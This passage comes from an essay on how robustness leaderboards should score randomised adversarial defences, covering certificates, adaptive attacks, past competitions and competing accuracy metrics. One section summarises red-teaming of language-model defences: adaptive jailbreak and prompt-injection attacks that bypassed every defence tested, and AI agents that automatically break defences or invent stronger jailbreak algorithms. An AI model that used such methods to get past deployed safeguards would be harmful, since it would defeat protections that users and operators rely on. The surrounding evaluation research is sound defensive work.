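and the best mixture is then always a fair coin toss, with a risk of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. For example, if both classifiers have a risk of 1/3 and $P$ is 1/6, a coin toss lowers the risk to 1/4. If the condition fails, the defender should just use the better classifier. A coin toss can therefore never bring the risk below half that of the less robust classifier.

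This was bad news for Pinot's mixture, because its second network had no robustness at all ($\eta_2=1$). Simple arithmetic is enough to show that the 55% was impossible. Suppose the first network was robust on 42% of the images, like the adversarially trained network in the comparison. On the other 58%, the attacker fools the first network, and the mixture is right at most 20% of the time. On the 42%, the attacker fools the second network, and the mixture is right 80% of the time. Accuracy can't exceed

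$$0.58\times 20\% + 0.42\times 80\% = 45.2\%,$$

which is almost ten points below the published figure.

Dbouk and Shanbhag went on to train new random ensembles with a method called BARRE. These roughly matched the robustness of adversarial training and of a deterministic ensemble while using a fraction of the computation. A random ensemble runs only one of its networks for each answer, while a deterministic ensemble runs all of them. This benefit is more modest than the one Pinot and colleagues claimed, and a separate track could show it by reporting the computation used for each answer alongside accuracy.

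### When a deterministic model can do as well

With only two classes, randomness is never necessary for robustness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this by turning a randomised model's probabilities into deterministic rules. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the model answers "class 1" on input $x$. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, one rule answers "class 1" whenever $h(x)$ exceeds $t$. The average risk of these rules, over all thresholds, is no higher than the risk of the randomised model, so at least one of them is at least as robust as the model.

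In the coin-toss example, suppose the correct answer is class 1. A threshold below ½ gives the rule "answer class 1 if either classifier does", which no perturbation can fool on this image. A higher threshold requires both classifiers to answer class 1, so either perturbation fools the rule. The two rules have risks of 0 and 1 on this image, and the coin toss has a risk of ½. The first rule does worse on images of the other class, where one mistaken classifier causes an error. But over the whole data set, one of the two rules is at least as robust as the coin toss.

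The argument fails with three or more classes. A counterexample has three equally likely images, A, B and C, each from a different class. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same in-between image, but can't turn all three into one. A deterministic classifier has to pick one label for each in-between image. To be robust on A, it must answer "A" for both in-between images that A can be turned into, so it fails on B and C. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 1/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability, which gives it a robust accuracy of 1/2 on all three images.

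*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies three conditions that the data must meet before randomness can help. It also constructs several data distributions on which randomness significantly reduces the best achievable risk. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem doesn't rule out a benefit there. But a constructed distribution is only evidence that a benefit is possible, and gives little indication of its size on photographs.

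Some defenders may not need a separate track. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to derandomise classifiers that add noise to their input, while retaining their performance. If the resulting model met RobustBench's other rules, it could enter the existing leaderboard.

### The smoothing certificate

Certificates give a firmer reason for a separate track, because they don't depend on the quality of any attack. Randomised smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$. For an image $x$, $g$ gives the answer that $f$ would give most often if Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ were present in every colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing that answer. Suppose that, under noise,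 $f$ chooses class A with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ still answers A for every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The length of a perturbation, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$.

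The formula can be derived by treating the noisy copies of $x$ as a cloud. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ shifts the cloud, and the new cloud overlaps the old one.

1. The defender knows only that $f$ answers A on at least a share $p_A$ of the old cloud. The worst possible $f$ would place those answers where the move makes copies least likely.
2. How much more or less likely a copy becomes depends only on its position along the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with A behind it. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.)
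3. The boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations ahead of the old centre. The move brings the centre closer to it by $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ standard deviations, so the probability of A is still at least $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\right)$.
4. By the same reasoning, the probability of any other class is at most $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\right)$.
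5. A stays ahead as long as the first of these values is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ is an increasing function, this means $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma>\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$, which rearranges to $\lVert\delta\rVert<R$.

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 could lower A's probability to 61% and raise another class's to 39%, but A would still win. A perturbation of length 0.64 could bring both probabilities to 50%.

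This certificate doesn't cover RobustBench's usual budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. To certify against a perturbation of that length with the same noise, $f$ would have to classify about 99.975% of the noisy copies as A.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer copies, but the program abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

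The ideal smoothed classifier $g$ is deterministic, but the program that approximates it is randomised. This randomness is enough to keep smoothed models off RobustBench, although Croce and colleagues accept other provably robust models and list one for CIFAR-10.

### How certified leaderboards handle randomness

Li, Xie and Li (2020) compared more than 20 methods in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, and compiled a leaderboard. Deterministic certificates are always valid, while probabilistic ones, such as Cohen's, have a small chance of being wrong. Researchers usually set the confidence level high, at 99.9% for example. Li and colleagues tested the two types separately because they "have different semantics" and apply to different kinds of model, but their leaderboard ranks both types together and marks the probabilistic results with an asterisk.

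The table gives the best results of each type among the top five for CIFAR-10, from publications up to August 2022.

| Limit on the perturbation | Best probabilistic | Best deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 per colour value | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| 8/255 per colour value | none in top five | 40.06% |
| Overall length of 36/255 | 65.6% | 59.16% |
| Overall length of 0.25 | 81% | none in top five |
| Sum of all changes of 1.0 | 63% | 63.07% |
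| Sum of all changes of 2.0 | 48% | 51.33% |

Neither deterministic nor probabilistic methods are best in every setting. A leaderboard that excluded randomised methods would have lost the best result in three of the six settings, and at the time only probabilistic methods could certify large networks on ImageNet. This is a precedent for ranking randomised models, but it supports a shared table that labels them as much as it supports two separate tables. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), by contrast, compared only deterministic methods.

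### What exclusion does to published scores

RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Because RobustBench doesn't accept randomised defences, their developers have to choose their own tests, and they have an incentive to choose tests that their defences pass.

The random resizing defence of 2018 shows how evaluating a randomised defence can go wrong. It can resize and pad a picture 299 pixels wide in 12,528 ways. Its developers tested it against three attacks, which were designed to fool the undefended classifier, the defence with one fixed combination of size and position, and the defence with a small set of fixed combinations. Athalye and colleagues, who later broke the defence with EOT, found that the third attack had overfitted to the combinations in that set.

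Even careful developers choose different test settings. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step, Croce and Hein used 20, and Pinot and colleagues could compute the average exactly. Scores from different tests can't show which defence is better. Deterministic methods have the same problem when nobody sets common rules. Mao and colleagues point out that researchers often tested certified training methods with different training schedules and certification methods, which made the published results hard to compare. They built *CTBench* to compare the methods under the same conditions.

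A separate track would do the same for randomised defences. It would also give attackers a public collection of models to work on.

### What a track would have to fix

The organisers would first need to choose and state a scoring rule. The simplest is expected accuracy per query, which Pinot, Dbouk and Gnecco Heredia and their colleagues all use. Other researchers let the attacker try repeatedly and count the attack as successful if the model errs once. Under either rule, the evaluator should score the finished adversarial images with fresh random draws, since the draws used during the attack may have been unusually favourable to the attacker.

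The number of runs per image determines the error bars. If the evaluator runs the model $k$ times on each of $N$ adversarial images and averages the results, the standard error from the random draws is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{Nk}} .$$

With one run on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error of a randomised defence's measured robust accuracy can be as high as 0.5 percentage points. In RobustBench's documentation, the top two CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies of 73.71% and 73.10%, a difference of 0.61 points. If both were randomised, the standard error of the difference could be 0.7 points, so the evaluator could not tell which was better. With 100 runs per image, that standard error would fall to 0.07 points.

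For certified models, the number of noisy copies matters even more. Even if $f$ classifies every noisy copy correctly, 100 copies can certify a radius of only $1.5\sigma$ at Cohen's confidence level, while 100,000 can certify $3.8\sigma$. Unless everyone uses the same number, a developer can improve a score just by using more computation.

The attack needs a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of draws per step. Twenty draws is a natural starting point, but *DRIFT*'s accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws. The organisers could keep doubling the number of draws until the score stops changing noticeably, and publish all the results. For a random ensemble, they should also publish each member's robust accuracy and the probability of using it. With those figures, anyone could have calculated the 45.2% ceiling for Pinot's mixture.

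The track would also need a limit on computation. *MEFA* reports an attack time of 13 minutes per image for one purification defence, so attacking 500 images would take about four and a half days. But with only 500 images, the choice of images alone can cause a standard error of 2.2 points. The organisers would have to either reject very slow defences or treat models a few points apart as tied.

### Would the second table be any more reliable?

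Croce and colleagues justify their rule on the grounds that reliability matters more than openness, and that reason applies just as well to a second table. Moving randomised models there would protect the ranking of the deterministic ones. But it wouldn't improve the attack, so the defence at the top of that table might still be the one the attack tests least well.

Error bars don't solve this problem, because they measure only the uncertainty from random draws. An attack that misses adversarial examples will miss them just as consistently over 100 runs. Pinot and colleagues calculated the average exactly, so their 55% contained no error from random draws, but it was still far too high. On a track that used their attack, the mixture would have ranked 13 points above adversarial training, although ARC later showed that the mixture was less robust. The mistake took two years to expose. A track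 with public models and a column for the best known attack might have exposed it sooner, but only if somebody had looked for a better attack.

This objection is much weaker against a track that admits only certified defences. Their scores are lower bounds, so a bad attack can't inflate them, and the organisers can set the chance of a false certificate in advance. Cohen's procedure specifies the number of copies and the error rate, so the track could open without waiting for a reliable attack on randomised models. It would probably contain few strong entries at 8/255, where smoothing certifies little. It would also leave out every randomised defence without a proof, including DiffPure, whose measured accuracy has changed between evaluations.

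## The case for admitting every defence and testing each with its own attack

Under a third policy, open admission, the leaderboard would accept every defence, and attackers would design a separate attack for each. The case for it draws on guidance that experienced attackers wrote for researchers who test their own defences.

### Why a defence needs its own attack

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a developer has to show that no attack works. Random testing is almost useless for this. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it. Carlini and colleagues also say that a test without adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility".

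That judgement covers deterministic defences too. On this view, a standard attack is never enough evidence for a new kind of defence.

The guidance also limits the attacker. Developers have to state a threat model covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and an attack breaks the defence only if it stays within that model. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker has to wait until the defence is final, and that if its developers then change it, somebody has to attack the new version. They compare this last attack to evaluating an ordinary model on its test set.

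They also recommend combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.

### Thirteen defences that had already passed

Tramèr and colleagues report that nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by 2020, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They needed no new techniques to break or weaken the thirteen defences they studied. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers are partly to blame, because these papers usually describe the attack that worked but not how anyone found it.

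One of the thirteen was a randomised detector. It compares the model's class scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies of that image, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They had also tried attacking it using PGD with EOT, with little success.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why. PGD makes the model far more confident in its wrong answer than it would be on an ordinary image, and the detector picks this up. Averaging over any number of noise draws would not have fixed the developers' original test, because the attack would still have had the wrong objective. Tramèr's team therefore used PGD to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught only 17% of the resulting images. When they applied EOT to this new objective, the detector caught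 none and the classifier mislabelled every image.

Another of the thirteen was deterministic. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump when the image changes very slightly. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. None of RobustBench's restrictions would exclude this network. Adaptive testing can require a lot of computation. Over 100 steps, this attack needed two million gradient computations per image, a thousand times as many as EOT with 20 draws.

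Adaptive attacks don't reduce every model's accuracy to zero, so a leaderboard can use them to rank defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) looks back on more than a decade of broken defences but still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, although it scales poorly and lowers clean accuracy.

### The competitions of 2017 and 2018

The large contest that came closest to open admission was the 2017 NIPS (now NeurIPS) competition, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. The published rules limited each program's running time but did not forbid randomness.

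A randomised defence came second. It combined the random resizing defence with an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. The organisers ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks, and afterwards also worked out each defence's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most:

| Rank | Defence | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural network that removes the perturbation | 95.3% | 11.8% |
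| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter that smooths the image | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Entry with the best worst-case result | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | The network from the second-placed entry, without randomness | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Adding randomness to the network raised its average accuracy by 15 points and its worst-case accuracy by 23. These gains are weaker evidence for randomised defences than they appear, because the attackers could neither see nor query the models and had to write generic attacks for unknown defences. When Athalye and colleagues later attacked random resizing directly, the defence failed completely. The averages are also misleading, since a defence could raise its average by resisting many weak attacks. Under its worst attack, the winner classified fewer than one image in eight correctly.

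In *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues proposed a contest to fix the first problem. They thought it much easier to resist generic attacks than attacks designed for a specific model, so they let attackers query each model. For each test image, they took the smallest perturbation that any of the five best attacks needed to fool the model. The model's score was the median of these values over all the test images. The organisers updated the top five attacks regularly so that attackers and defenders could respond to each other.

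The change seems to have affected which defences did well. A denoising network had won in 2017, but *Guessing Smart* (2018), by a participant in the new contest, reports that none of the winning models were denoisers and that most used a form of adversarial training. The winning method, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean perturbation size.

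But the contest that let attackers adapt to each model also required deterministic decisions. One of the organisers' example models contained "frozen" noise, which stayed the same for every query. The scoring rule probably made the ban on randomised models necessary, because an attacker would get credit for a tiny perturbation if a randomised model made one unlucky mistake on an almost unchanged image. The two contests therefore tell us little about how randomised defences would fare on an open leaderboard, since neither tested them against attackers who could adapt to each model.

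### Benchmarks without a deadline

Croce and colleagues also point out that a competition captures only the best defences at its deadline. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) built a platform to which new methods could be added. They tested 16 models with 15 attacks and placed no restrictions on the models. Three of the models were randomised: one injected noise into the network, one randomly resized and padded its inputs, and one had a robustness certificate.

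Adversarially trained models were the most robust overall. The randomised defences generally did better than others against black-box attacks that query the model, but this alone doesn't show whether they had fewer adversarial examples or only made the queries less informative. The order of two defences could also change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps, so Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against both instead of publishing one number per model. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a larger benchmark from the same group, also uses these curves. They would be especially useful for randomised defences, since a curve still falling at the last step shows that the attack stopped too early.

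The benchmark was open but relied mainly on a shared list of attacks. Croce and colleagues object that it left out some of the best defences and attacks, and that in a few cases its robustness figures were higher than those reported by the defence's own developers. An open leaderboard is no improvement if its attacks are weaker than those in the original papers.

RobustML took the opposite approach and ran no standard attack. Its website collected developers' claims about their defences alongside outsiders' evaluations. Croce and colleagues call it a valuable contribution, but say that outsiders didn't submit evaluations often enough for it to give a comprehensive picture of the field. If no outsider attacks a defence on such a site, the only figure available is the developers' own, so the defence looks strong.

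Researchers have little reason to write an attack for each defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to report breaking eight, ten or thirteen at once. But a leaderboard needs somebody to attack each new defence soon after it is submitted.

Prize money might encourage people to attack each defence individually. In the contest that Brown and colleagues planned, any team that broke a previously unbroken defence would receive a small prize, and the organisers would publish each week's adversarial images. A cheaper safeguard would be to run a standard attack on every entry and mark those that nobody has attacked individually, so that readers at least know which scores to distrust.

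### Defences of language models

The same problem has returned with language models. Developers try to protect them against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones. An evaluator can make the model always choose the most likely word, but people may use it with randomness switched on. Banning randomised models would exclude the way most language models are ordinarily run.

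Two well-known benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, aim to make results comparable. In a survey of robustness testing, *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes HarmBench as covering 18 attack methods and 33 target models, and JailbreakBench as a set of 100 harmful behaviours with a growing repository of attack results. A shared list of methods or behaviours lets researchers compare models, but it can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

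Adaptive testing of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections has produced overall results similar to those for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that bypassed all twelve defences tested. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites this result as evidence that defences can appear robust against fixed attacks and still be vulnerable. It also cites another group that bypassed all eight defences it tested.

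It is hard to rank defences using adaptive attacks. *RATION* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, optimised attacks against that defence and then reused them unchanged on its rivals. The paper acknowledges that this may make the rivals look less vulnerable than they are. It also tested a fixed attack that took its own defence into account, but this succeeded less often than the benchmark's ready-made attacks, so an adaptive attack is not necessarily stronger than a generic one.

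*APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence for agents, uses a fairer procedure. A language model writes a separate attack for each defence, using feedback from that defence, and the evaluators then freeze the attack and measure its success. Every defence faces the same attacker and procedure, so a leaderboard could use this approach to get some of the comparability of a standard attack while still tailoring the attack to each defence.

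### Agents that write attacks

Ordinary computer security depends heavily on human ingenuity. *The Attacker Moves Second* contrasts this with image classifiers, where algorithms such as PGD need little compute and break defences far better than any human could by hand. But PGD still needs a goal and usable gradients. A person had to notice that PGD made the images too easy for the randomised detector to detect. AI agents, which can read code, run experiments and revise their plans, might take over this part of the work.

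*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether agents can break adversarial defences. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on those versions is below half its clean accuracy.

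| Agent's language model | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the later conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). Even a perfect agent would score below 100%, because some defences are fairly robust. For example, RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model keeps well over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

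The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to rebuild each published defence in a form that it could attack, and managed this for 31 of the 51. It obtained gradients for 22, succeeded with a single gradient step on 13, and completed a full attack on 11. It failed at the first stage on some randomised defences that it had in fact rebuilt correctly, because it treated the rebuilt version as wrong when its outputs didn't exactly match the original's. Two runs of the original wouldn't have matched either, so comparing averages over many runs should fix the problem.

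The agent had more trouble with masked gradients, which exist but point in a useless direction. It never found the right remedy for them, and finding such remedies is the skill an adaptive attacker needs most. However, these results are from models of 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the figures are a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026.

Newer work contradicts the strict version of the 2020 claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a fixed computing budget and had them invent, program and test attack algorithms for language models without human help. The agents' algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against one model, they succeeded on up to 80% of requests that the agents had not seen during development, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. The paper presents this as an early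 sign that agents can automate "incremental" security research. The result makes it much more plausible than it was in 2020 that an agent can work out an unfamiliar image defence, although it doesn't show this.

### Would cheap attacks be enough?

Cost would no longer be a good reason to reject open admission. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees and took roughly 20 to 45 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. At those prices, a leaderboard's organisers could attack 120 models for between $61 and $449. They could also repeat the attacks whenever a better agent appeared, so that old and new entries faced the same attacker.

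Reliability is a harder problem. If a leaderboard had relied on the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have had no working attack on the 20 defences that the agent couldn't rebuild. Their scores would have stayed close to clean accuracy, and many would have ranked above well-tested models.

The organisers could require entrants to supply a version of the defence that runs on current software and returns gradients. This would also restrict entry, but much less than a ban on randomness would. They could also test the agent on defences that human experts have already broken. If it failed to rediscover most of those attacks, its failure to break a new defence would be little evidence that the defence is robust. The agent's language model may have been trained on the published attacks, so a good result on old defences would be weaker evidence than a bad one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, giving agents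 the relevant attack paper did not significantly help them, but a stronger agent could make better use of it. New defences with deliberately hidden weaknesses would be a better test.

An agent also can't make the defence run faster. A single attack on a slow purification defence would take days, and an agent that learns from its failures needs several attempts. An open leaderboard would therefore still have to limit how much computation a defence may use.

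## What robust accuracy means when a model's answers vary

Whichever entry policy they adopt, leaderboard organisers have to decide how to score a defence that classifies the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Croce and colleagues gave this problem as one of their reasons for excluding randomised models, and nobody has settled it since. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the proper treatment of randomness in evaluations "remains a subject of debate". The disagreement is partly about attacks, but it also arises because researchers report different quantities under the same name.

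### Three scores for one model

Suppose the attacker has already chosen a perturbation for each of $N$ test images. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model classifies attacked image $i$ correctly on a fresh random draw. Evaluators can turn these probabilities into a score in at least three ways.

Single-draw accuracy is the share of images that the model can be expected to get right if it sees each of them once:

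$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

Majority accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is the model's most common answer over many draws. If the model's answers to any given image vary between at most two classes, this is the share of images with $p_i>\tfrac12$.

Resubmission accuracy is the share that the model can be expected to get right every time if the attacker sends the same image $M$ times. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

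$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,M} .$$

For a deterministic model every $p_i$ is either 0 or 1, and all three formulas give the same number, which is ordinary robust accuracy.

In an invented example with three attacked images, a model classifies a ship correctly with probability 0.95, a frog with probability 0.6 and a deer with probability 0.4, and its wrong answers for each image are always the same class. Its single-draw accuracy is $(0.95+0.6+0.4)/3=65\%$. Its majority answer is right for the ship and the frog but wrong for the deer, so its majority accuracy is two out of three. Over ten submissions, the probability that it classifies the image correctly every time is $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$ for the ship, 0.006 for the frog and 0.0001 for the deer, so its resubmission accuracy is about 20%.

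Now imagine a large test set with equal numbers of ships, frogs and deer like these, and compare the model with a deterministic one whose robust accuracy is 60%:

| Score | Randomised model | Deterministic model |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 65% | 60% |
| Majority of many draws | 67% | 60% |
| Right on both of 2 submissions | 47% | 60% |
| Right on all of 10 submissions | 20% | 60% |
| Right on all of 100 submissions | 0.2% | 60% |

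The randomised model ranks higher if the attacker gets one try and lower if the attacker gets two. Improving the attack would not resolve the disagreement in ranking, because the probabilities are the same in every row.

An evaluator can't calculate one score from another. A model that classified each of the three images correctly with probability 0.65 would also have a single-draw accuracy of 65%, but its majority accuracy would be 100% and its accuracy over ten submissions would be 1.3%. To calculate all three scores, an evaluator needs to estimate $p_i$ for each image by running the model on it many times.

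Wang, Fu and colleagues prove in *DiffHammer* that an unbiased estimate of resubmission accuracy requires at least as many draws per image as the attacker has submissions. For example, an evaluator who runs the model only once on the frog image will record a correct answer 60% of the time, although the model's chance of answering correctly on all ten submissions is 0.6%.

The differences are large in practice too. Wang and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 42.5% when averaged over ten draws, and at 22.7% when an input counted as a failure if any of the ten draws was wrong. Without an attack, the figures were 91.0% and 76.6%.

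The scores differ because the model gets some images right only some of the time. Carlini and colleagues advise attackers to seek adversarial examples that work consistently over a moderate number of random draws. If an attack succeeds in this way on an image, $p_i$ is close to 0 and the image counts as a failure under any of the scores. A strong enough attack would therefore remove much of the disagreement, at least for weak defences.

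### An attacker who keeps asking

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue for resubmission accuracy. They consider an attacker who needs only one error and can query the model cheaply and without risk. This attacker can keep sending the same input until the model gets it wrong, without gradients, class scores or further optimisation. They call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeatedly ask their parents for the same thing.

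Their argument compares a randomised defence with its deterministic counterpart, which is the same defence with its random numbers fixed.

1. On a given input, the randomised defence is right with probability $p$.
2. The developers of the counterpart pick one random draw and keep it. That draw also gets the input right with probability $p$, so over many inputs the two versions have the same expected accuracy on a single query.
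3. If the attacker sends the input $M$ times, the randomised defence is right every time with probability $p^M$, which is smaller than $p$ unless $p$ is 0 or 1.
4. The counterpart repeats its first answer, so the extra queries gain the attacker nothing.

Lucas and colleagues write the conclusion as an inequality for each input, but it holds only on average over the choice of the fixed draw. If that draw misclassifies the frog, the counterpart is always wrong on it, while the randomised defence still has a 0.6% chance of classifying it correctly in all ten submissions. This makes little difference over a whole test set.

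They tested the argument on randomised smoothing with the CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they added Gaussian noise to 100,000 copies and recorded how the underlying classifier labelled each one. They shuffled these labels, divided them into groups of $n$, and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. With $n=100$, the number Cohen and colleagues used for prediction, this gave 1,000 predictions per image, and they calculated the probability of an error from these. The deterministic version used the same $n$ noise patterns for every query, so it needed only one prediction per image.

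As the number of submissions grew, the accuracy of randomised smoothing fell, while that of the deterministic version stayed level. Randomised smoothing did worse at every group size $n$ tested, including 100. Its answers varied most at $n=1$, because each prediction depended on a single noisy copy.

None of these images had been attacked, though. The experiment shows that a randomised classifier eventually mislabels some ordinary photographs if someone keeps sending them. That is a real weakness, but it is weak evidence about adversarial examples. Lucas and colleagues also took the most common label however close the vote was, whereas Cohen's procedure would have abstained on some of these images.

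The argument also assumes that both versions receive the same input, but a white-box attacker who knows the deterministic counterpart's fixed draw can design a perturbation for it. In the coin-toss example from game theory, a coin chooses between two classifiers with different weaknesses. The attacker wins on the first try if the toss is fixed, but if the coin is tossed again for each query, the attacker succeeds half the time on the first try and 99.9% of the time within ten. The randomised model is never worse here, although after ten tries the difference hardly matters. Lucas and colleagues' claim that a randomised classifier is "always more vulnerable" to a persistent attacker is therefore too strong. Whether it is more vulnerable depends on how much harder the randomness makes it to find a good perturbation, which they examined separately by attacking deterministic counterparts.

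There is still good reason to take resubmission seriously on a leaderboard. Robust accuracy for a deterministic model assumes an attacker who can search the whole perturbation set and needs to succeed only once. Under single-draw accuracy, the attacker of a randomised model can plan just as freely but gets only one attempt. If the two figures are listed side by side, the randomised model has faced an easier test.

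### Scoring the averaged classifier

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, take almost the opposite view. They treat the random draws as a means of calculating something that isn't random. If $T(x)$ is the randomly purified version of image $x$ and $f$ is an ordinary classifier, they define the defended model as

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\big[f(T(x))\big] ,$$

the average of the class scores over all possible purifications. $F$ always gives the same answer to the same image. In practice, the defence approximates $F$ by averaging the scores from many purifications. EOT attacks this same average, so Hill and colleagues argue that a defender should answer with it too. In their view, a fair evaluation has to be based on $F$.

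Averaging scores and taking a vote can classify the same image differently. Suppose the correct class beats its rival by 1 point on each of two draws and loses by 4 points on a third. It wins the vote two to one, but its average score is two thirds of a point behind, so the averaged classifier gets the image wrong. Evaluators have to state which rule the defence uses.

Hill and colleagues mainly object to evaluations that use only one draw, or the 10 to 30 that attackers typically average. They found many borderline images, whose predicted label still varied with about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150.

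The risk of mistaking bad luck for a successful attack grows quickly if the evaluator checks the image after every step and stops at the first error. Suppose a model classifies an image correctly 99% of the time and the attack doesn't change that. After 50 steps with one check each, the chance that the evaluator has recorded a break is 39%. After five such runs, it is 92%. The evaluator has in effect measured resubmission accuracy over 250 submissions, perhaps unintentionally.

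To avoid this, Hill and colleagues rechecked every apparent success. At each attack step they averaged 15 draws to compute the gradient and to see whether the model still gave the right answer. If it didn't, they averaged 150 draws and counted the attack as successful only if that average was also wrong. Even then, they thought leftover randomness probably caused some of the successes in attacks lasting hundreds of steps.

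The *MEFA* framework, which shares an author with *Stochastic Security*, completely separates the attack from the scoring. It saves the adversarial images after the attack, then scores them with as many fresh draws as the evaluator wants. Rescoring takes 27 seconds for the defence that took 13 minutes per image to evaluate in the standard way. An evaluator could use the same saved images to estimate all three scores.

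Averaging over random draws can raise or lower a score, because it makes a model more consistent whether it is usually right or usually wrong. In one set of *MEFA* tests on a diffusion defence, averaging 50 draws instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 88.8% to 93.3%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 43.5% to 41.8% at a budget of 8/255. Under a weaker attack, with the perturbation's overall length limited to 0.5, averaging raised accuracy from 70.0% to 77.6%.

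The averaged classifier is attractive for a leaderboard because it gives one answer per image, so the original definition of robust accuracy applies again. But it has two drawbacks.

People may not run the model that the leaderboard scored. Hill and colleagues' defence takes 1,500 steps to purify an image once, so an answer based on 150 draws takes 225,000 steps. An operator who has only enough computing power for one draw gets a less reliable model than the one that was scored.

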